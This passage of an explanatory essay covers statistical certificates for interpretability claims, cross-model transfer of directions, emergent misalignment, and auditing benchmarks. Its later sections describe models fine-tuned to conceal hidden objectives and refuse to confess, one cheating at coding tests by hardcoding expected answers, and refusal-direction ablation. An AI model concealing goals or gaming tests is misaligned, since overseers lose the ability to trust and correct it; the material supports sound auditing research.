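The 0.0167 is an example of what He and colleagues call the information distance, *D*\*. It measures how much each trial does, on average, to distinguish the real mechanism from the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. In this example, that is a mechanism with a success rate of exactly 90%. They prove that any certificate that is sure to accept the true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

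log(1/α) / *D*\*

trials. For a true success rate μ and a threshold τ, the distance is

*D*\* = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With a true rate of 91%, the same arithmetic gives

0.91 × ln(0.91/0.90) + 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.10) = 0.010055 − 0.009482 = 0.000573

and 3.00/0.000573 is about 5,200 trials.

| True success rate | *D*\* for "more than 90%" | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
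| 99% | 0.0713 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.0167 | 180 |
| 92% | 0.00237 | 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.000573 | 5,200 |
| 90.1% | 0.00000557 | 540,000 |

Near the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, which affects any result that depends on a cut-off. For example, a researcher using a 90% threshold will say that a circuit has two heads if the best pair succeeds 90.1% of the time, but that it needs more if the pair succeeds 89.9% of the time. Establishing this seemingly large difference between two heads and three could take hundreds of thousands of trials.

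Many experiments allow several kinds of trial, such as different swaps or different neurons to record. The general definition is

*D*\* = max over *w* of min over θ′ of Σ *w*(*a*) × KL(*P*(*a*, θ) ‖ *P*(*a*, θ′))

Here θ is the real mechanism and θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false. *P*(*a*, θ) gives the probability of each result from a trial of kind *a*, and *w*(*a*) is the share of trials of that kind. The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of the results differ between the two mechanisms. The researcher chooses the mix of trials that best distinguishes the real mechanism from the closest θ′.

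If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials is enough. An example from He and colleagues compares two tiny networks, one with feedback between its units and one that is a simple chain. After two steps, both networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so trials that only set the input and read the output at that point can never tell them apart. Recording a single inner unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

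In practice, a certificate takes more trials than the minimum because nobody knows the true rate in advance. The running score above is a bet on 95%, and if the true rate is 91%, the score tends to shrink even though the claim is true. He and colleagues therefore spread their stake over bets on 95%, 92.5%, 91.25% and so on. In their tests on live models, the median number of trials was three times the minimum. At that ratio, a true rate of 95% would take about 540 trials and a true rate of 91% about 16,000.

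They treat the choice between candidates in a similar way. The first set of heads that a search proposes gets half the stake, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. Only trials run after a set has been proposed count towards its score, so the luck that helped it win the search doesn't inflate the score. With a twelfth of the stake, the third set's own score has to reach 20 × 12 = 240, which raises the number of trials needed at a true rate of 95% from about 180 to about 330. Sharing the stake equally among 10²⁶ possible sets, roughly the largest number in their tests, would raise it to about 3,800.

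### Registering claims in advance

He and colleagues tried this on seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were name completion, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For most models, they proceeded as follows:

1. They searched for promising sets of heads on 256 pairs of prompts.
2. They estimated the success rates of the best sets on 4,000 more pairs.
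3. They wrote down each claim, its candidate sets and the predicted number of trials, and stored a digital fingerprint of the file so that nobody could change it unnoticed.
4. They ran new trials until the score reached 20 or the budget ran out.
5. They checked each successful set on thousands of fresh pairs.

They tested 223 claims and certified 220, using 32 to about 45,000 trials for each. All 220 sets also scored above their thresholds on the fresh pairs, although five did so too narrowly for that check to be conclusive by itself. The number of trials fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. They also certified a claim about the mechanism behind refusals.

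The three failures all concerned a threshold of 98% in the smallest model. The sets that the team tested most succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time after 200,000 trials each. Even at a success rate of 98.1%, the minimum is about 115,000 trials, so these claims may well be true but required too many trials to establish.

Registration prevents a team from lowering the threshold after a disappointing result, and it puts the failures on record. It adds little computation, since the searches and pilot estimates used about 8 million interventions and the certificates used about 335,000.

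Showing that something does not exist takes far more trials than showing that it does. Researchers can show that a set of heads is sufficient by finding one set that works, but to show that no smaller set is sufficient, they have to rule out every smaller set. At the 90% threshold, ruling out every head individually took between 672 and 2,560 trials, and ruling out every pair took 110,000 to 330,000. The claim that only one direction controls how much a chatbot explains is also a claim that something does not exist, because it means that no other direction has that effect.

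### Other statistical tests of circuits

The first systematic tests were pass-or-fail. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested whether a circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it destroys the ability, and whether it contains unnecessary connections. Two circuits built into models by hand behaved as expected. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed two of the tests, one passed one, and two passed none. The circuit for name completion could lose about 20% of its connections without becoming less faithful, and another could lose about half. But the discovered circuits matched their models much better than random circuits of the same size did.

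In the first two tests, a circuit passes if the data don't show a problem, so a bad circuit can pass because the researchers ran too few trials. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. For a certificate, the data must support the claim, so too little data leaves it unproven.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies running tests to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a behaviour that a patch restores. On the name-completion task, a circuit of 13 heads restored an average of 97.2% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. To certify that the average was above 90%, a cautious method that ignores how much the results vary needed 1,875 trials. A betting method, similar to the running score above, needed only 102 because the results varied little.

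Asiaee's method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that have already failed, if they reweight the results to match the original mix of interventions. In one test, this raised the number of trials needed for certification from 64 to 131, but it can find failures sooner. If a team picks the best of several explanations, Asiaee's simplest correction is to divide the error level by the number of candidates. Asiaee and colleagues also give a minimum number of trials for any valid test, and a way to predict the number needed before starting.

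Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid sampling by proving that the output of a circuit in an image model stays close to the full model's output for every small change to a given image. There is no comparable way to list every small change to a request for advice, so tests of helpfulness will have to rely on samples.

None of these methods shows that an explanation is the right one. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity reliably from identifying the causal structure, and the method only estimates the quantity. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete or will generalise.

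### Noisy judges and related prompts

A program can check each result in the name-completion task without error, but a judge of helpfulness makes mistakes. These mistakes bring the observed success rate closer to what it would be if the claim were false.

If each vote on a reply is wrong at random with probability *e*, two votes agree with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². People agreed with their own earlier votes 68% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of 20%. Suppose an intervention really improves 95% of replies, and a team wants to certify that it improves more than 90%. With this error rate, the observed rate would be 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%, and the 90% threshold would become 74%. The minimum number of trials would rise from about 180 to about 1,250.

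The team also has to allow for uncertainty about the error rate itself. He and colleagues simulated a noisy sensor in a small network and calculated 95% intervals for a property of the network. The interval contained the true value in only 31 of 256 datasets when they ignored the noise, in 89 when they estimated the error rate but treated the estimate as exact, and in all 256 when they allowed for the uncertainty in that estimate.

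Running more trials cannot correct a systematic bias, such as a judge's preference for long replies. If the judge gives the same verdicts for an intervention that only lengthens replies as for one that makes them more useful, *D*\* is zero for a claim about usefulness, and the team needs a different measure.

The certificates also assume that each trial is an independent draw. Teams often write a few situations and then produce many versions of each. If a team writes 20 situations with 50 versions each, and results within a situation have a correlation of 0.2, the standard correction from survey statistics is

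1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 93

so the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 93 independent ones. The team could instead average the results within each situation and count the average as one trial, since Asiaee's method accepts any score between 0 and 1. It would then have 20 trials and need many more situations.

### Choosing a threshold and a set of prompts

Nobody knows what success rate would make an explanation of helpfulness good enough, and the choice of threshold greatly affects how many trials are needed. If the true rate is 92%, certifying "more than 90%" takes at least 1,260 trials, while certifying "more than 85%" takes 133. A team that has seen its pilot results can register the easier claim and be almost sure of success. The certificate would be valid, but the team would still need to explain why 85% matters.

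When the team compares a direction with a control, zero difference is a more natural threshold. The team tries both on the same prompts and tests whether the real direction does better on average. In one of Asiaee's comparisons, two ways of simplifying an image classifier differed by 3.3 percentage points. The cautious method gave a margin of error of 6.7 points, so the true difference could have been zero. The betting method narrowed the margin to 1.6 points, which ruled out zero.

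A certificate covers only the stated claim, for the kinds of prompt and intervention that the team sampled. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The simplified network agreed with the original 98.4% of the time when each test swapped about a tenth of its units, and Asiaee could certify agreement above 95%. Agreement fell to 55.9% when each test swapped about half of the units.

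Suppose 60% of the messages sampled to test the expertise direction are about the original topics, 20% are about tax, and 20% come from people whose vocabulary doesn't match their knowledge. The direction closed 76%, 50% and 20% of the gap in these groups, so the average is about 60%. The team could certify that it closes more than half the gap on average, although it closes only a fifth for the last group. Registering a separate claim for each group would prevent this. To keep the total error level at 5%, the team would test each claim at a third of that level, which would take about 37% more trials per claim.

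## Does the same mechanism appear in other models?

A certificate covers only the model that the team tested. Developers often replace their chatbots, so a team that has explained how one chatbot adjusts to a user's expertise will want to know whether the explanation fits the next one. If it does, this may also be evidence that the explanation was right, since an accident of one training run is unlikely to recur in another.

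Two models can share a mechanism in three different senses.

| What the models share | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The same attention heads control the behaviour in both models | Find the most influential heads in each model, compare the lists, and swap the heads' activations between models |
| Representation, up to a change of coordinates | Both models arrange users from beginner to expert, but along different axes | Fit a map between the two sets of activations, then move a direction across and steer with it |
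| Algorithm | Both models estimate expertise first and then decide what to explain | Check that matching interventions have matching effects and that both models make the same kinds of mistake |

Two models can share a representation without sharing an algorithm. The two addition networks that Zhong and colleagues compared both placed numbers on circles, but one added angles and the other averaged points. Models can also share an algorithm but implement it differently, for example if one does with a single attention head what another does with three.

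Comparing components by position makes sense only for models with a common starting point, such as two fine-tuned copies of one chatbot. Reordering the heads within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's output. So the fourth head of a layer in one training run has no special connection to the fourth head of that layer in another.

### Moving a direction to another model

To carry a direction from model A to model B, a researcher runs the same texts through both models and fits a linear map, *M*, that predicts B's activations from A's. The map is needed because the two models' activations usually have different numbers of dimensions, so the direction can't be copied directly.

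*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that steering directions and probes need different rules. Suppose the first coordinate in model B is always twice the first coordinate in model A, and the second coordinates are equal. The steering direction (1, 1) in A then becomes (2, 1) in B, because the same change in meaning moves B's first coordinate twice as far. But a probe that adds A's two coordinates has to halve B's first coordinate before adding, so its weights become (0.5, 1). In symbols,

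steering direction: *δ*(B) = *M* *δ*(A)

probe: *w*(B) = *N*ᵀ *w*(A)

where *N* is a second map, fitted from B's activations to A's, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. If the map is a pure rotation, both rules give the same vector. Otherwise, a researcher who moves a steering direction by the probe's rule may wrongly conclude that it doesn't transfer.

The texts used to fit the maps are unrelated to the concept under test, so a transferred direction will fail unless the map happens to align how the two models encode the concept. The same paper points out that even when the direction works, the test shows what it does in model B, and the two models may still represent the concept differently.

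This test also needs controls. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation using some concepts and then steers the second model towards concepts left out of the fit. It compares the results with those from the second model's own vectors, random directions, and a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs of concepts. The shuffled rotation is the most important control because it would show whether any rotation works about as well. The paper concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors meant to reduce toxic text from two small Llama 3 models to a larger one. In most cases they had similar effects to the larger model's own vectors, although models from one family probably share much of their training data.

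### Ten training runs of one model

Pythia-160m is a small language model with 144 attention heads. Its ten available training runs differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. He et al. compared all ten on the name-completion task, where the models' accuracy ranged from 91% to 99%.

For each run, they looked for the smallest set of heads where interchange interventions at the last token succeeded more than 90% of the time.

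| Heads needed | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| One | 2 |
| Two | 4 |
| Three | 3 |
| At least three (the smallest set found had five) | 1 |

Tests of every head and all 10,296 pairs of heads ruled out smaller sets. The 90% threshold exaggerates some of the differences between runs but can't explain all of them, since the best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and only 23.6% in another.

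The number of heads needed also changed during training. In the run the team followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the size of the smallest sufficient set of heads changed twelve times between consecutive saved versions. An explanation that names particular heads can therefore become outdated even though accuracy stays high.

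Model size doesn't explain the differences either. Three Qwen models recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy. The middle one, with 1.5 billion parameters, needed exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger ones each needed three. Different seeds sometimes give the same count, though. Five copies of GPT-2 small trained with different seeds all needed exactly two heads for name completion.

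These counts show where the answer is at the last token but give little information about how the model worked it out. The ten Pythia runs clearly differ in their components but may still share an algorithm. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a difference that looks deeper. Most of its models had specialised attention in the second layer, but one extra seed reached similar accuracy with specialised attention in the first. The paper leaves open whether the solution is unique and doesn't treat this seed as evidence against the mechanism found in the other models.

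A less detailed claim can hold in more models. He and colleagues also studied refusals in five chat models, looking for a suitable direction in each model separately. Ablating that direction cut the share of harmful requests the models refused from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction found in the same way made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. So the claim "removing one direction stops this model from refusing" is true of all five. Testing whether the five directions correspond to one another would require a map between the models.

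### Comparing explanations without finding them

Researchers can sometimes test whether two models share an algorithm before they know what it is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from a definition. Two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can list every such network, so their method works with a sample:

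1. The researcher locates each model's circuit for the task, without working out what the circuit computes.
2. They make variants of each model by ablating or altering parts outside its circuit. These parts shouldn't affect the behaviour, so each variant should have the same explanation as the original.
3. They record activations from the first model, one of its variants and the second model. The distance between two networks is the error that remains when a linear map predicts each one's activations from the other's.
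4. They score 1 if the first model is at least as close to its own variant as to the second model, and 0 otherwise.
5. They repeat the comparison with the two models' roles reversed, and then run the whole procedure *n* times with new variants.

If *s* is the total score, the result is

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If the models work differently, each should be closer to its own variant almost every time. Ten rounds give 20 comparisons, and a score of 19 gives a congruity of 1 − |1.9 − 1| = 0.1. If the models share an explanation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, and a score of 11 gives a congruity of 0.9.

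Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six transformers by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each with different weights and architectures. Congruity was high between models with the same explanation. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely related two algorithms were.

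Sun and Toneva then turned to name completion in trained models. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit and Pythia models of every size use another. Congruity gave the same grouping, averaging 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, but only 0.13 between them. They could not fully explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160m and GPT-2 medium.

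This doesn't necessarily conflict with the ten training runs, in which even copies of Pythia-160m needed different numbers of heads, because the number of heads can vary while the algorithm stays the same. Sun and Toneva note that larger Pythia models use more components but keep the same explanation. Measuring congruity between the ten runs would show whether they also share an algorithm.

The method can also compare two tasks. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it labels words by part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens, and clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar. A moderate score such as 0.48 may mean very little without a baseline.

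### What the comparison assumes

Sun and Toneva prove that distance between activations limits how similar two explanations can be:

difference between explanations ≥ (*d* − *e*) / (*L* + 1)

Here *d* is the distance between the two models' activations. The allowance *e* covers differences in the models' outputs and activations that don't fit the linear description well. *L* is the most that the recorded activations can change for a given change in the circuit. If *d* is 0.5, *e* is 0.1 and *L* is 1, the explanations differ by at least 0.2.

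The proofs assume that *L* is finite, so a small change in the circuit can't cause an arbitrarily large change in the activations. They also assume that the two models' outputs differ by at most a fixed amount, that the distance between two implementations depends only on certain observable parts, and that researchers can approximately recover those parts from the activations.

There is also an upper limit on the difference between two explanations, which would let a researcher conclude that they are nearly the same. It includes a term for how much networks with the same explanation can differ. Very different networks would fit a vague explanation, such as "the model works out what the user wants", so the term would be large and similar activations would be weak evidence that the explanations match.

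Helpful replies fit these assumptions poorly. Two chatbots can give good but very different answers to the same message. Researchers also need a circuit before they can make variants, and nobody has located one for helpfulness in general. Congruity also depends on how much each variant differs from its original. A barely altered variant will be closer to its original than any other model could be, so congruity will be near zero whatever algorithms the models use. A narrow judgment with a checkable outcome, such as whether a stated preference applies, would suit this test much better.

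### A behaviour that no rule defines

The best evidence on a behaviour without a specification comes from emergent misalignment, in which a chat model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can start giving harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions. No rule defines a misaligned answer, so researchers rely on judge models to identify one, as they do for helpfulness.

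In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed a direction in each of several models of this kind by subtracting average activations. Nadaf reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that the cosines between these directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one model's direction throughout that model cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating the same direction in two models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

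Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether models with a shared representation also share components. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model's activations towards that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. With random rankings, the expected number would be about 0.001.

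To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers replaced the top five heads' contributions in each copy with those from the original model. In the finance copy, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing random heads in the same layers raised the rate to 55.3%. The effect was weaker in the medical copy, where the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, and to 33.5% when random heads were replaced instead.

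They then moved the three shared heads' activations from one copy to another and measured how strongly the second copy preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one:

share recovered = (with the other copy's heads − with the original model's heads) / (unmodified − with the original model's heads)

In the finance copy, the average preference was 0.013 unmodified, −0.107 with the original model's heads and −0.037 with the medical copy's heads. The original heads lowered the preference by 0.120, and the medical heads recovered 0.070 of that, or about 58%. Averaged over prompts, the six possible transfers recovered between 59% and 119%. The heads seem to have a similar function in all three copies, but the evidence comes from only nine prompts, and the transfers used prewritten answers instead of free replies.

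In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the directions don't always match. They used a wider range of training data, including code with security flaws and unpopular tastes in art and music. They also rewrote some of the advice as code without changing its content.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
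| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The directions were similar when both datasets looked like ordinary conversation, and much less similar when one looked like code. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. It isn't clear why removing a nearly perpendicular direction made the model so much worse. Ablating random directions would help to show whether many ablations do this.

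*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises stronger doubts. It found the behaviour itself more fragile than earlier work suggested, with only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. It suggests that some of the apparent misalignment may come from quirks of the datasets and the evaluation.

### Why agreement can mislead

The fine-tuned models in these studies were less independent than their number suggests. Soligo and colleagues, Nadaf, and Haseeb and Tahir each compared copies of a single original model, so whatever the copies share may predate fine-tuning. Nadaf tested this by having a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical replies, attributed first to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one. Nadaf used the differences in the model's activations to define a small subspace before any fine-tuning. Blocking this subspace throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7%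 to zero, while blocking a random subspace left the rate at 27.5%. Blocking Nadaf's subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have removed more than misalignment. Still, the result suggests that separate fine-tunes draw on something they all inherited. If so, their agreement is better evidence about the original model than about chatbots in general.

Models can also agree because they share an architecture. Most language models read their final activations with a linear step, and Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that this forces any property read that way into a fixed subspace. They trained transformers on modular division and replaced the final linear step with a small non-linear network. With some seeds, the models still arranged the numbers in circles, and a linear probe worked on them. With others, the models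 reached about 95% accuracy without circles, and a linear probe scored only about 20%. If several chatbots have a direction for expertise, part of the reason may be that they all have linear output layers. The same may be true of the Assistant Axis, which looks similar in three chat models.

Circuits can also overlap because of the method used to find them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two automatic methods to find circuits for six tasks in five models. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, on the measure that Méloux and colleagues applied to resampled circuits, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. With that method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. If a team used this method on two chatbots and found an overlap of 0.5,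 they would learn very little about the behaviour they were studying.

These figures are for circuits made of whole attention heads and larger blocks. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for the larger parts. Whether two models seem to agree can therefore depend on the level of description, so researchers should choose that level before comparing the models.

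A good baseline is the overlap for a behaviour that should have a different mechanism. For the misalignment heads, a researcher could rank the heads in a copy fine-tuned on harmless medical advice. If the same three heads ranked highest, they might respond to any kind of fine-tuning. For the expertise direction, the team could transfer a politeness direction between the same two chatbots and check whether it also changes how many terms the replies explain.

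### What disagreement leaves standing

When a direction fails to transfer to another model, the explanation may still be true of the original model. The Olmo model's own direction reduced its misalignment, regardless of the insecure-code direction's effect. Similarly, one head carries the answer in two of the ten Pythia runs, but it would be a mistake to claim that Pythia-160m in general completes names with one head.

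The two comparisons may also have used different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that one model can use different mechanisms for variants of the same task, although it did not find this among its arithmetic prompts. If a team uses medical questions to study expertise in one chatbot and cooking questions in another, it could mistake a difference between topics for a difference between models.

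If the team moves the expertise direction to a new chatbot, using the same messages, and it closes only 10% of the gap between replies to beginners and experts, the team should look for a new direction in that chatbot. If the new direction closes 70% of the gap on held-out messages and passes the same controls, the new chatbot also represents expertise, and the problem lies in the map between the models or in how they arrange the information. If no direction works, the new chatbot may infer expertise in a less linear way, or it may respond only to surface features such as jargon. In either case, a developer could not rely on the old direction to monitor the new chatbot, but only the failure to find a new direction casts doubt on the wider claim that chatbots estimate expertise before selecting what to explain.

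## Can the methods be checked on models with a planted behaviour?

Nobody knows how a commercial chatbot adjusts its explanations to the user, so a team can't look up whether its account of the expertise direction is right. But the team can test the same method on models where it knows the answer and count how often the method is right.

Suppose the team trains 20 copies of a small chatbot to explain fewer terms to experts, and 20 more to explain fewer terms to anyone who uses jargon. A colleague who doesn't know which copy is which applies the method to all 40. The result is "expertise" for 16 of the first 20 and for 4 of the other 20 (these numbers are invented). If both accounts of the real chatbot seemed equally likely beforehand, getting "expertise" there too raises the probability of that account to

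0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

Testing a method on models with planted mechanisms can reveal both false alarms and what the method misses, whereas an untrained network can reveal only false alarms. However, the calculation assumes that the method works as well on the real chatbot as on the trained copies. The test's value also depends on how much researchers know about the planted mechanism.

| Model | What researchers know | What they don't know |
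|---|---|---|
| Weights compiled from a program | The algorithm and the part that performs each step | Whether a trained network would look similar |
| Network trained to follow a given causal structure | Which part holds each variable, as closely as training achieved | How each part computes its variable |
| Language model fine-tuned to have a hidden habit | The training data and the intended behaviour | Which parts produce the behaviour, and how |

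### Networks with a known circuit

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains that these weights are readable because of how the compiler works, not because of training. A method could therefore succeed on compiled weights and fail on trained ones.

InterpBench, a collection of small transformers, reduces this problem by retraining compiled networks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes the method, called strict interchange intervention training. Researchers pair each part of the compiled circuit with a part of a new network, then train the new network as follows:

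1. They make the same interchange intervention in both networks and compare the outputs.
2. They adjust the new network's weights to reduce any mismatch.
3. They penalise any effect on the output from parts outside the intended circuit.

The new network's weights and activations resemble those of a normally trained transformer, but researchers still know its circuit. The same paper labels the role of 163 components in 84 such circuits, so others can test automatic explanations against the labels. Sun and Toneva used this kind of training to produce networks that share an algorithm but have between two and six layers.

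Planting a circuit often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 networks to the collection. 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce the original program's behaviour on held-out inputs, and one program took too long to compile. Only the eight that trained successfully remained, and these may also be easier to interpret than the ones that failed.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

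*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks and models. The tasks are name completion, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Four of the five models are ordinary language models. The fifth is a network that the team trained to complete names using a known circuit.

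The benchmark's first track tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The researchers keep the top-ranked connections, from 0.1% to 100% of the total, and replace the others with their values from a different prompt. They then measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer:

faithfulness = (circuit's preference − preference with everything replaced) / (whole model's preference − preference with everything replaced)

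If the whole model's preference is 3, the circuit's is 2.4, and the preference with everything replaced is 0, faithfulness is 0.8. One score measures how far faithfulness is from 1 across all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. Another measures how well the circuits perform across the same sizes, and favours parts that help the model get the answer right.

For the network with the known circuit, the researchers can check directly whether a method ranks the circuit's connections above the others, using AUC-ROC.

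| Method of ranking connections | AUC-ROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from full faithfulness in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patch each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimate the effect of patching from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Estimate it in several smaller steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Estimate the effect of replacing each value with its average | 0.78 | 0.28 |

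Patching each connection separately gave the best result on GPT-2 small but did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this happened because the method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it can misjudge connections that matter only in combination. The two results come from different networks, and a single known circuit is a small sample. Still, a team that had used only GPT-2 small would have had no sign that the method could do this badly. Across the whole track, the methods that estimate effects from gradients in several steps did best.

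The second track tests whether methods can locate one variable of a hypothesised algorithm. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If a researcher copies the "carry" variable from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Distributed alignment search did best overall. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features with only a few active at a time, did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

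For the carry variable, swaps at the best layer in Llama produced the predicted answer only 66% of the time, and no method got above 46% in Gemma. The methods may have missed the variable, or the models may add without carrying. Testing the same methods on a network trained to carry the one would help distinguish these explanations.

### Can auditors find a hidden habit?

Although nobody can write a program for helpfulness and compile it, researchers can fine-tune a language model to have a particular habit, then ask an auditor who doesn't know about the habit to find it. They call such models "model organisms", after the animals biologists use in experiments.

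Marks and colleagues created a well-known model with a planted behaviour in 2025. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who used a version of it, the model's training text included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. Its hidden objective is to please reward models, which can conflict with helping the user, since one of the listed biases is against recommending a visit to the doctor.

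*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found this objective. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and the same people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 habits each, such as flattery or deferring to users who are wrong. They taught each habit through either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then trained the model not to confess, again in two ways, which produced 56 models. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

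| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus the model's continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus messages that the model writes as the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus replies with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The middle three tools use only the model's text. They worked well when a second language model generated many varied prompts for them, but were otherwise no better than conversation.

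Tools that use the model's internals helped with some models. In models that learned the habit from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. In one model sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the number of successful attempts from 1 to 8 out of 16, but writing the opening of the model's reply for it, which needs no access to internals, raised it to 15. As in *Pando*, a fair test of these tools needs a strong behavioural baseline.

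Auditors also failed to use good evidence. One model had learned to cheat at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these.

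An attempt succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is right, so the success rate measures how often auditors miss the planted habit but not how often they report habits the model doesn't have. A correct guess also doesn't show which parts of the model produce the habit, so these benchmarks test only one part of a mechanistic explanation.

### How natural language autoencoders work

The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026 use three models that begin as copies of the same language model:

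1. The target model, whose weights stay fixed, processes some text. The researchers record its activation for one token at a chosen layer.
2. The second model, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The third model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
4. The researchers measure the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.
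5. They train the reconstructor to reduce this error, and use reinforcement learning to train the verbaliser to write descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The score is the share of the variation in activations that the descriptions recover:

share recovered = 1 − (average error of the rebuilt activations / average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and rebuilding from the description gives 3, the share recovered is 0.7. For the three Claude models the team studied, the share was 0.6 to 0.8.

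Descriptions can score well without being true or even readable, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code. To make this less likely, the researchers first trained both models on readable summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be processing as it read each text. They acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The share recovered fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Simulation scoring works similarly, but it tests a description against one neuron's activity instead of a whole activation.

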